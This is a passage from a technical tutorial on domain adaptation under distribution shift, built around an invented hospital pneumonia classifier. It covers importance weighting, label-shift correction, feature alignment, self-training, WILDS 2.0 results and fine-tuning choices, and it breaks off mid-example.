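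*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) introduced the third method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). KLIEP builds w(x) as a sum of smooth bumps centred on target cases. It sets the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of log w(x) over the target cases, while keeping the average of w(x) over the source cases at 1. Without that constraint, it could increase the target average by raising every weight. Developers choose the width of the bumps by checking the result on held-out target cases.

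### Overlap and effective sample size

All three methods rely on the overlap assumption from the previous section. The ratio is undefined where Pₛ(x) is zero, so the weighted average leaves out any cases there. The software still prints a number, with no warning that it covers only some of the new hospital's cases.

Rare cases cause trouble too, because they get large weights and a few of them then dominate the average. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

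n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The effective sample size, n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², comes from the variance of a weighted average. If the loss on each case has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², the same as a plain average of n_eff cases.

With 1,000 source films and the weights of 1.5 and 0.75 above, n_eff is 889, so the hospital loses little information. It loses far more in the earlier case, where one kind of film makes up 20% of the target but appears only once among the 1,000. That film gets a weight of 200 and the other 999 get about 0.8 each. The sum of the weights is 1,000 and the sum of their squares is about 40,640, so n_eff is about 25, which means the test set is only as informative as one of about 25 equally weighted films.

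Whole images usually produce weights of this kind, because a network that can nearly always identify a film's hospital gives almost every source film a weight close to zero. Developers can cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. Lipton and colleagues note that a biased estimate made without weights may be preferable to an unbiased one with a very large variance.

### Weighted training and large networks

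Weights used in training can also lose their effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They weighted mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried.

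The reason is that a large network can classify every training image correctly. Weights decide which mistakes a model should make when it has to make some, and this network makes none. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the weights also eventually stop affecting where the network draws the boundary between cats and dogs. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the network's confidence until only the images nearest the boundary matter. For linear classifiers, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest images on each side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot move this boundary. Giving an image a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and two more copies in the same place don't move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting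 for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) works out the theory for deep networks.

Byrd and Lipton also found cases where importance weights do matter. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored part of the importance weights' effect, so how much they count depends on the strength of an unrelated setting. Dropout, another common regulariser, did not restore it. Discarding some images of one class, instead of reweighting them, clearly changed the network's answers. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with the more extreme weights, its answers took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas engineers typically stop after three or four.

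Later work traced the problem to the loss function. Wang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that falls off more slowly as confidence grows, and the weights again had a lasting effect. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. In their theoretical analysis, the best weights were roughly the cube of the ordinary ones. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) found that the size of the weights governs a trade-off between average and worst-case accuracy. So for large networks the density ratio alone no longer determines which weights to use, and a hospital would need labelled films from its own site to choose them. These difficulties affect only training, not weighted estimates of the error or corrections to a finished model's outputs.

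### Correcting for a changed rate of illness

Under label shift the weight depends only on the class: w(y) = Pₜ(y)/Pₛ(y). The invented hospital therefore needs two weights, one for ill patients and one for healthy ones, and it can calculate both once it knows its rate of illness, π.

The confusion-matrix method gets π from the flag rate. The sensitivity of 0.90 and the false-positive rate of 0.10 still hold under label shift, so

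0.34 = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π), and π = (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30.

The weights are 0.30/0.10 = 3 for ill patients and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for healthy ones.

With more than two classes there is one such equation for each answer the classifier can give. The confusion matrix holds the coefficients: how often the classifier gives each answer for cases of each class. Epidemiologists were using a forerunner of this estimator in 1966. Lipton and colleagues, who call their version black box shift estimation, proved that it converges on the right answer under three conditions:

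1. Only the class frequencies have changed.
2. Every class at the target also occurs at the source.
3. The matrix is invertible. With two classes, this just means that the sensitivity and the false-positive rate differ.

The classifier does not have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate imprecise. If the hospitals measured all the rates on 1,000 films at each site, the standard error of the 30% estimate is about 2.4 percentage points. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.40 would reduce the divisor from 0.80 to 0.20, so any error in the flag rate would cause four times as large an error in the estimate.

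Once the hospital has the two weights, it can correct the scores without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given film x is proportional to P(y)P(x|y) at each site. P(x|y) has not changed, so it cancels when one site's probability is divided by the other's. What remains is

Pₜ(y|x) = w(y)Pₛ(y|x) / Σⱼ w(j)Pₛ(j|x),

where the sum runs over the classes and makes the corrected probabilities add up to 1. A film with a score of 0.50 becomes

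(3 × 0.50)/(3 × 0.50 + 0.78 × 0.50) = 0.79.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, combined this formula with another way of finding π, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It uses the scores themselves instead of yes-or-no flags:

1. Start from the source's rate of illness.
2. Correct every film's score with the formula, using the current rate.
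3. Average the corrected scores to get a new rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rate stops changing.

The simplest version of the example has only two scores. At the source, half of the flagged films and 10 of the 820 unflagged ones belong to ill patients, so every flagged film scores 0.50 and every unflagged film scores 0.012. EM's estimate of the illness rate starts at 10%, rises to 18%, 24%, 27% and 29%, then settles at 30%, the same answer as before. Real scores vary from film to film, and EM can use that variation, which is lost when each score is reduced to a flag, but it needs the scores to be reasonably accurate probabilities.

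Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes, then removed cases from the test data until the smaller class made up 20% of it.

| Collection | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | After EM | With the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
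| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Correcting the outputs helped every time, but the test was favourable because removing cases at random produces pure label shift. On artificial data, correcting when nothing had changed slightly reduced accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the new rate fits the scores significantly better than the old one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which EM, applied to recalibrated scores, clearly beat the confusion-matrix methods, and claims a further improvement on two standard image collections.

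### When the rate of illness is not the only change

If the 34% flag rate is partly due to the new scanner, with 20% of patients ill and a false-positive rate of 0.20, the correction gives the wrong result.

| Probability that the patient is ill | Flagged film | Unflagged film |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 50% | 1.2% |
| Corrected for the estimated rate of 30% | 79% | 4.5% |
| Corrected for the true rate of 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
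| True value | 53% | 3.0% |

For flagged films, the original score was closer to the truth than the corrected one. Learning the true rate of illness from another source, such as discharge records, would fix only part of the error, because the formula would still use the old false-positive rate. The standard error of 2.4 points doesn't reflect this error either, because it measures only chance variation.

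The largest study of how often this matters in practice is *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023). It started from 14 collections of images, text and tables whose domains already differed in appearance or population, including tumour slides from different hospitals. Garg and colleagues then varied the class proportions at the target, which gave 560 pairs of source and target. They trained more than 30,000 models with 13 popular methods, most of which retrain or adjust the network using unlabelled target data.

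These methods often beat the source-only model when the class proportions were stable. When the proportions changed severely, all but one of the popular methods typically did worse than the source-only model. Two additions recovered most of the lost accuracy. During training, Garg and colleagues balanced the classes in both domains, using the model's predictions as labels for the target. Afterwards, they estimated the target's class proportions and corrected the outputs with the formula above. Together, the additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point without a shift. No method was best everywhere, and on text the source-only model with corrected outputs did best overall.

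The estimates of class proportions were good enough to help in *RLSbench* even though the label-shift assumption was false. More recent results are less encouraging. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) measured how much of the gain from knowing the true proportions the standard estimators achieved when other shifts were present. They achieved 29% to 43% of it on images of everyday objects, but only 5% to 18% on measurements of single cells, where the measuring process had changed. The cell data are the closer parallel to a new scanner. Estimators that compare the cases' features directly did better, reaching 69% on the cells and 59% on the objects, but the best estimator was different for each dataset. Even a rough estimate can be useful, since moving only 30% of the way from the source proportions to the true ones gave half of the gain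 in the same experiments.

An estimator can also miss a difference in how sites record diagnoses. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) studied a case in which the target's annotation standard could not represent one of the classes. None of the estimation and detection procedures it tested revealed this, so the information had to come from the documentation of the patient group.

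### Reviewing and confirming an output correction

Correcting the outputs is easier to approve than weighted training, which produces a new network. The correction leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds one formula with two constants, 3 and 0.78. A reviewer can recalculate both constants from the flag rate, the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the source's rate of illness. Removing the formula restores the approved model exactly.

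With two classes, the correction also keeps the films in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. But the hospital may flag different films. If it wants to flag every film that is more likely than not to show pneumonia, the cut-off on the original score falls from 0.50 to 0.21. The hospital can estimate the sensitivity and false-positive rate at that cut-off from the source's test films, so in this case much of the old evidence still applies. All of this assumes that label shift is the only change, and the hospital needs its own labels to confirm that.

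*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a way to test the correction as diagnoses come in. The hospital first chooses the correction using earlier films and then keeps it fixed. For each new film with a confirmed diagnosis, it divides the probability the corrected model gave to that diagnosis by the probability the original model gave, and multiplies these ratios together. If the original probabilities are right, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The hospital can therefore check the product after every film and stop as soon as it exceeds 20.

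In the invented example, each flagged film that shows pneumonia multiplies the product by 0.79/0.50, or about 1.6, and each false alarm multiplies it by 0.21/0.50, or about 0.4. If 79% of flags are correct, the product should exceed 20 after about 16 flagged films. If the scanner is the cause and only 53% are correct, the product will tend to shrink by about 16% with each film. Choi tested the method only in simulations, and warns that a correction in the right direction but of the wrong size can also pass the test. From a pass, the hospital could conclude that the corrected scores predict its diagnoses better than the original ones, but not that 30% of its patients are ill.

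## Learning from unlabelled target data: feature alignment and self-training

Reweighting cannot help much when a new scanner produces images unlike any in the source data. The usual methods then retrain the network on labelled source films and unlabelled target films together. In feature alignment, the network is trained to represent films from both sites similarly. In self-training, the network predicts labels for the target films and is then trained on those labels.

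### Matching the statistics of the features

A neural network classifier has two parts. The feature extractor turns a film into a list of numbers, its features, and the label predictor turns those features into a probability of pneumonia. Alignment methods train the network to minimise

source loss + β · d(source features, target features),

where d is a distance between two sets of features and β (most papers write λ) sets how much that distance counts. The idea comes from the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Alignment tries to reduce the source error and the divergence between domains, but leaves the joint error to chance. Setinek and colleagues note that alignment methods differ mainly in their choice of d, and that in large comparisons the well-known ones usually score about as well as the winner.

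The simplest choice compares covariances, which record how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of Western movies, where most people wear hats, so a "head" feature tends to occur with a "hat" feature. Their method, CORAL, gives the source features the target's correlations:

1. Scale each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one in both domains.
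2. Calculate the covariance matrices Cₛ and Cₜ, and add 1 to each diagonal entry to keep the calculation stable.
3. Multiply the source features by Cₛ^(−1/2), which removes their own correlations.
4. Multiply the result by Cₜ^(1/2), which adds the target's correlations.
5. Train a classifier on the adjusted source features with their original labels, and use it on the target.

Steps 2 to 4 take four lines of code. With 4,096 features per image, they ran in under a minute on a laptop. A later version, Deep CORAL, adds the difference between the covariances to the training loss, so the network learns new features instead of adjusting fixed ones.

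Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ. Suppose a feature is always −1 or 1 at the source, with equal probability. At the target it is 0 half of the time and otherwise −1.41 or 1.41. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so CORAL finds nothing to correct. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect the difference. Write s and s′ for the features of two source films, t and t′ for those of two target films, and k for a measure of similarity:

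MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)].

With a Gaussian k, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two films move apart, the example gives 0.036 instead of zero. The choice of k determines which differences MMD measures. Sun and colleagues point out that if k is the polynomial (1 + s·t)², minimising MMD is much like CORAL.

Optimal transport treats the source films as piles of earth and looks for the cheapest way to move them onto the target films. A transport plan γᵢⱼ states how much of source film i's weight goes to target film j. The method chooses the plan that minimises

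Σ γᵢⱼ · cost(i, j),

where the cost grows with the distance between the two films' features. Every source film must send out all its weight, and every target film must receive its full share. If the cost is simply the distance, the minimum is the Wasserstein distance, which engineers can use as d during training. Alternatively, they can move the source films along the plan, keep their labels, and train a classifier on them in their new positions.

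### Adversarial training

Instead of using a fixed formula for d, an engineer can train a domain classifier to find differences and a feature extractor to remove them. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the best-known network of this type, DANN. Its loss is

E = L_label − β L_domain.

L_label is the average cross-entropy of the diagnoses on source films. L_domain is the domain classifier's average cross-entropy on source films plus its average on target films. If the domain classifier can only guess, each average is log 2, or about 0.69, so L_domain is about 1.39.

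The feature extractor and label predictor try to minimise E, while the domain classifier tries to maximise it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network processes a batch of labelled source films and unlabelled target films.
2. The label predictor changes to make fewer mistakes on the source diagnoses.
3. The domain classifier changes to make fewer mistakes about which hospital a film came from.
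4. The feature extractor changes to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a gradient reversal layer that lets ordinary training software do all this at once. Networks learn by passing gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss, backwards from the output to the input. The reversal layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier, where it passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −β on the way back. Without the reversal, the feature extractor would learn to make the two hospitals easier to tell apart. Engineers discard the domain classifier after training.

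A domain classifier's failure to distinguish source films from target films is, by itself, little evidence that the features are useful for diagnosis. A feature extractor that turned every film into the same list of numbers would make the two domains indistinguishable, but nobody could diagnose pneumonia from those numbers. The label loss prevents this on the source films, which have labels, but it doesn't directly constrain the features of the unlabelled target films.

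### Why perfect alignment can fail

Suppose that alignment succeeds completely, so the features have the same distribution at both hospitals. The label predictor sees only the features, so it has to flag the same share q of films at each. If 10% of patients are ill at the source and 30% at the target, q cannot be right for both. The difference between the share flagged and the share ill is the false-alarm share minus the missed share, so it can't be larger than the error rate. Therefore

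Rₛ(f) + Rₜ(f) ≥ |q − 0.10| + |q − 0.30| ≥ 0.20.

Training on source labels pushes q towards 0.10. A perfectly aligned network that made no mistakes on source films would flag 100 of every 1,000 target films. Since 300 of those 1,000 patients are ill, it would miss at least 200 of them. If the higher rate of illness were the only change, the source-only model would miss 30 ill patients and wrongly flag 70 healthy ones, so alignment would raise the target error from 10% to at least 20%.

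Optimal transport has the same difficulty. Suppose there are 1,000 films from each hospital, and 100 of the source films and 300 of the target films are of ill patients. At least two-thirds of the weight those 300 target films receive must then come from source films of healthy patients.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

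Rₛ(f) + Rₜ(f) ≥ ½ (J_labels − J_features)².

Here J is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. J_labels is this distance for the class frequencies, and J_features is the distance for the features. The bound applies when J_labels is at least as large as J_features, and it rises as alignment brings J_features towards zero. For rates of 10% and 30%, perfect alignment gives a bound of only 0.023, so the direct argument is much stronger. Zhao and colleagues also showed that using a separate feature extractor for each site doesn't avoid the bound.

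Equal class frequencies don't make alignment safe either. In their counterexample, source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both domains. The feature extractor adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, so both sets run evenly from 0 to 1 and are perfectly aligned. But label 1 now covers the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%. Alignment has raised the joint error from zero to its worst possible value, and there is no way to detect this from unlabelled target data.

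Zhao and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they trained DANN on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. A hospital that retested an aligned model on its old source films could therefore see the model's score rise even though it had become worse for the hospital's own patients. This test can show whether retraining has damaged the model at the source, but not whether it has helped at the target.

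### Taking the classes into account

Ordinary alignment ignores diagnosis when it compares films, so it can swap the classes, as in the counterexample, or mix them, as *DIRL* (2020) explains for transfer from simulation to reality. Class-conditional alignment tries to match ill patients with ill patients and healthy with healthy. Because the target films have no diagnoses, it uses the network's own predictions instead. CDAN, one such method, gives the domain classifier each film's features multiplied by the film's predicted class probabilities. This helps if the predictions are mostly right.

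In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues showed that the lower bound also applies to CDAN, and proposed weighting the source films as well. With the weights from the output correction, 3 for ill patients and 0.78 for healthy ones, the weighted source has 30% ill patients, like the target, so matching the two no longer forces errors. The method estimates these weights from the confusion matrix and updates them throughout training.

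This assumes generalised label shift, meaning that films of the same class have the same distribution of features at both sites, even if the images look different. Where this holds, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate on the worst class. The invented classifier misclassifies 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so its two error rates add up to at most 0.20.

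To test the method, Tachet des Combes and colleagues changed the class frequencies by keeping only 30% of the source images from half of the classes. VisDA has computer-generated images of objects as its source and photographs as its target, while the source and target images in Office-Home are different styles of picture.

| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | Weighted DANN with the true class frequencies |
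|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, original frequencies | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, altered frequencies | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, altered frequencies | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Altering the frequencies reduced DANN's gain on VisDA from 13.5 points to less than 4, and weighting recovered most of the loss. CDAN did better than DANN, scoring 60.2% on the altered VisDA task, and weighting raised its score to 65.8%. All these scores are optimistic because they record the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

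The estimated weights can also be wrong. If the invented hospital's scanner causes part of the 34% flag rate and only 20% of patients are ill, the first estimate will still be 30%. Weighting the source to 30% ill when the target is at 20% leaves a gap of 10 points, as large as the gap without weights. The estimate may improve as the features become more alike, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues have no proof that it reaches the true value, and in their experiments it did not quite reach it.

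### Self-training and its errors

Self-training does without a distance between domains. Its basic form, pseudo-labelling, works like this:

1. Train a model on the labelled source films.
2. Use it to predict the diagnosis for each target film.
3. Keep the predictions above a confidence threshold, such as 0.95, and treat them as labels.
4. Train on the source labels and these pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

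In self-training, a teacher model supplies the labels and a student model learns from them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) compares three versions of self-training. Pseudo-Label uses one model in both roles and updates the labels with every batch of images. FixMatch does the same, but takes the label from a slightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict that label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student keeps the teacher fixed while the student trains to completion, then makes the student the next teacher.

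A student trained on a teacher's labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the invented hospital's scanner has doubled the false-positive rate, 160 of the 340 films flagged in every 1,000 belong to healthy patients. Without a confidence threshold, 47% of the student's positive training labels would be wrong, and 20 ill patients would be labelled "healthy". A student that reproduced all these labels would have the teacher's 18% error rate but be more confident in its predictions. A threshold helps only if wrong predictions tend to be less confident than right ones, and a scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy may well cause confident mistakes.

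A student can do better than its teacher only by disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. Suppose 100 target films are so similar that the student gives them all the same answer. If the teacher labelled 80 correctly, the student will follow the majority and correct the other 20, but if the teacher labelled only 40 correctly, the student will get all 100 wrong. Theoretical guarantees for self-training therefore require that the teacher is right about most films in each group of similar ones, that films of different classes seldom resemble each other, and that the student gives similar films the same answer. FixMatch encourages this consistency in the student by using heavily altered images. Confirming that the teacher is right often enough requires target films whose true labels are known.

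### Adapting without source data

Feature alignment needs source films for comparison, but these may be unavailable. The vendor may not have shared them, or the files may be too large to move, as Li, Jiao and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Adaptation*. Source-free adaptation does not need the source films and usually relies on some form of self-training.

Li and colleagues train a second network to generate images in the style of the target for a chosen class. A discriminator judges whether each image looks like a real target image, and the existing classifier judges whether it shows the chosen class. The classifier then trains on the generated images, which in turn helps the generator. Two further terms in the loss favour confident predictions on real target images and penalise changes to the weights:

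penalty = ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where θ is the adapted model's weights and θₛ the source model's. The penalty makes training more stable. It might also appeal to a safety assessor because it keeps the new model close to the approved one, but a small change in weights can still alter the diagnosis for many films near the cut-off.

If the old classifier mistakes haze for pneumonia, then when used as a judge it will accept hazy images as examples of pneumonia. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about pseudo-labels in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*. More of the labels are wrong when the shift is larger, so self-training is least reliable where a hospital most needs it. They cite results in which one source model, adapted to different targets, reached over 90% accuracy on one and about 60% on another.

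Their own method relies only on predictions with low entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. It assigns each of the remaining images a new class and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the image as that class while keeping the target's style. They report gains of up to 18.6% over the best earlier method on pictures of everyday objects. A generator that can redraw an object convincingly may not depict pneumonia accurately, so a hospital would need radiologists to check the generated films before using them.

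### Continued pre-training

Unlabelled data can also improve a network before it is trained on diagnoses. In continued pre-training, engineers take a network already trained on a large general collection, train it further on unlabelled target data with an artificial task, and then fine-tune it on the labelled source data. For text, the usual task is masked language modelling, which hides some of the words and trains the network to predict them. For images, the SwAV method sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put differently altered copies of the same image into the same cluster.

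This process doesn't use guessed diagnoses, so there are no false labels to reinforce. But the network may learn features from the artificial task that don't matter for the diagnosis, and the final training still uses only source labels. If radiologists at the two hospitals follow different standards, the network can't learn the target hospital's standard through continued pre-training.

### Results on WILDS 2.0

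The field's standard test sets consist largely of photographs, sketches and digits. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS 2.0, which used more realistic shifts. It added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing datasets, covering wildlife photographs, tumour slides, satellite images, wheat fields, molecules and text. They trained each method more than once and tuned its settings on labelled data from domains outside both the training and test sets. The table gives average scores on the target; higher is better. The pre-training column refers to SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text.

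| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, accuracy | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, F1 score | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
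| Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads, accuracy | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

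Most methods did no better than ordinary training on source labels, and many did worse. Only Noisy Student and SwAV produced clear gains, and only on tumour slides and satellite images of land use. The tumour slides are closest to the invented example, because the model has to work at a new hospital whose staining gives the slides different colours. On these slides, DANN scored 13.6 points lower than ordinary training, a case of negative transfer, although results varied widely from run to run.

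Some of the improvement on tumour slides required no target data. The ordinary training in the table already included randomly altered images, with colour changes that imitate differences in staining. These alterations raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, and SwAV then raised it to 91.4%. The successful methods depended on such alterations, which engineers know how to make for photographs but less so for molecules or text.

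FixMatch and Noisy Student both use pseudo-labels and altered images, yet their scores on tumour slides differ by almost 16 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch may do worse because it updates its labels with every batch from the start of training, before the model has learned much. They also tested most of the methods on a standard shift from photographs to sketches, where all except CORAL beat ordinary training. Faulty implementations therefore probably don't explain the poor results, and success on the standard tests is weak evidence that a method will work when a model moves between hospitals.

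Labels helped far more than unlabelled images did. In land-use classification, Noisy Student used unlabelled images to raise accuracy in the worst region by 3 points. When Sagawa and colleagues instead used ordinary training with the true labels for those images, that accuracy rose by almost 24 points, to 58.7%.

### Large pretrained models

The networks in WILDS 2.0 were small by current standards, and many engineers now start from models trained on far more data. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from the internet, can classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes, without labelled training images for the task. According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), adaptation methods built on CLIP often adjust its text prompts or apply the older ideas, using its predictions as pseudo-labels or using it to help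 align the two domains.

*Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) compares CLIP with DIFO++, a source-free method that transfers CLIP's knowledge to a source model. DIFO++ outperformed unadapted CLIP on every task. Averaging the source model's predictions with CLIP's beat CLIP alone by up to 7.2% on most datasets, and DIFO++ beat that average by a further 6.2%. DIFO++'s developers reported these figures themselves, on benchmarks that include VisDA, so the results don't show how the method would perform on WILDS or in a hospital.

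Researchers have studied some large models much less than others. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) found far fewer adaptation studies for DINOv2, a Meta image model trained without labels, than for CLIP, though several of the DINOv2 studies concern medical images. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) says the use of such models in domain adaptation has not been fully investigated.

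Large pretrained models provide a better starting point, but this evidence does not overturn the WILDS result that unlabelled target data often fail to help under realistic shifts. These models also change what a fair comparison requires. A hospital that uses CLIP to adapt a model should compare the adapted model with both the source-only model and unadapted CLIP on the hospital's own labelled films. Otherwise, it could credit the adaptation with accuracy that CLIP already had.

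## Fine-tuning on labelled target data

Once a hospital has had radiologists label some of its films, it has to decide how much of the model to change. Changing more of the model can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labels and overwrites more of what the model learned from the source data. The sizes in the table are for ResNet-50, a common image network that represents each image as 2,048 features.

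| Method | What changes | Numbers to learn | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off | The score above which the model flags a film | 1 | Scores have risen or fallen but still rank patients well |
| Recalibration | The conversion of scores into probabilities | 2 | The same, when doctors use the probabilities themselves |
| Last-layer retraining | The step from features to diagnosis | About 2,000 | Concept shift, with features that are still useful |
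| Low-rank adapters | Small additions to frozen weights | Often 2% of the weights or fewer | Large models with a moderate number of labels |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | About 24 million | Large changes in the images, with many labels |
| Retraining on mixed data | Every weight, using source and target cases | About 24 million | One model has to serve both sites |

### Moving the cut-off

To catch 90% of ill patients, the hospital can set the cut-off so that 90% of its labelled ill patients score above it. If 20% of its patients are ill, 250 randomly chosen films will include about 50 ill patients, and the true sensitivity would typically be within about 4 percentage points of 90%.

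Recalibration fits two numbers, a and b, that turn the scores into more accurate probabilities:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). As long as b is positive, neither method changes how the model ranks patients. Both can therefore correct for a scanner that raises every score by a similar amount, but not for one that makes only some healthy lungs look ill. If the invented hospital's scanner doubles the false-positive rate to 0.20 but leaves sensitivity at 0.90, a higher cut-off can bring the false-positive rate back to 0.10, but the classifier will then miss more ill patients.

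Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, compared choosing a new cut-off with fine-tuning at four National Health Service trusts in England. They trained a small neural network at each trust to detect COVID-19 from the records of emergency admissions, then tested it at the others. They aimed for a sensitivity of 0.85. The table gives averages over the imported models and the AUC of a model trained only on the trust's own data.

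| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new cut-off | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUC, unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, local data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

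A new cut-off recovered much of the lost sensitivity but caused more false alarms. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. Some of the original loss may have come from data handling, because each trust scaled its records without knowing how the source trust had scaled its own.

Training from scratch on local data beat fine-tuning at the three trusts with more than 10,000 patients each. Fine-tuning did better at Bedfordshire, which had 1,177. This suggests that an imported model is most useful where labels are scarce, although Bedfordshire's margins of error were wide.

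### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

Retraining only the last layer, also called linear probing, keeps the network's features and learns a new way to combine them. Full fine-tuning changes the features too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten image tasks. They adapted pretrained networks both ways using labelled images from one distribution, then tested them on new images from that distribution and from a different one.

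| Method | Accuracy on the labelled distribution | Accuracy on the other distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

When a hospital adapts a model, the labelled distribution consists of its own films. The other distribution could be any kind of film missing from the labelled sample, such as films from a machine the hospital buys next year.

A model with two inputs shows how full fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose the right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced one feature, x₁ + x₂, and the last layer multiplies it by a number v, which starts at 0. In every labelled example, x₂ is 0.

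1. Training only the last layer raises v to 2. The model now calculates 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right for all inputs, including those unlike the labelled examples.
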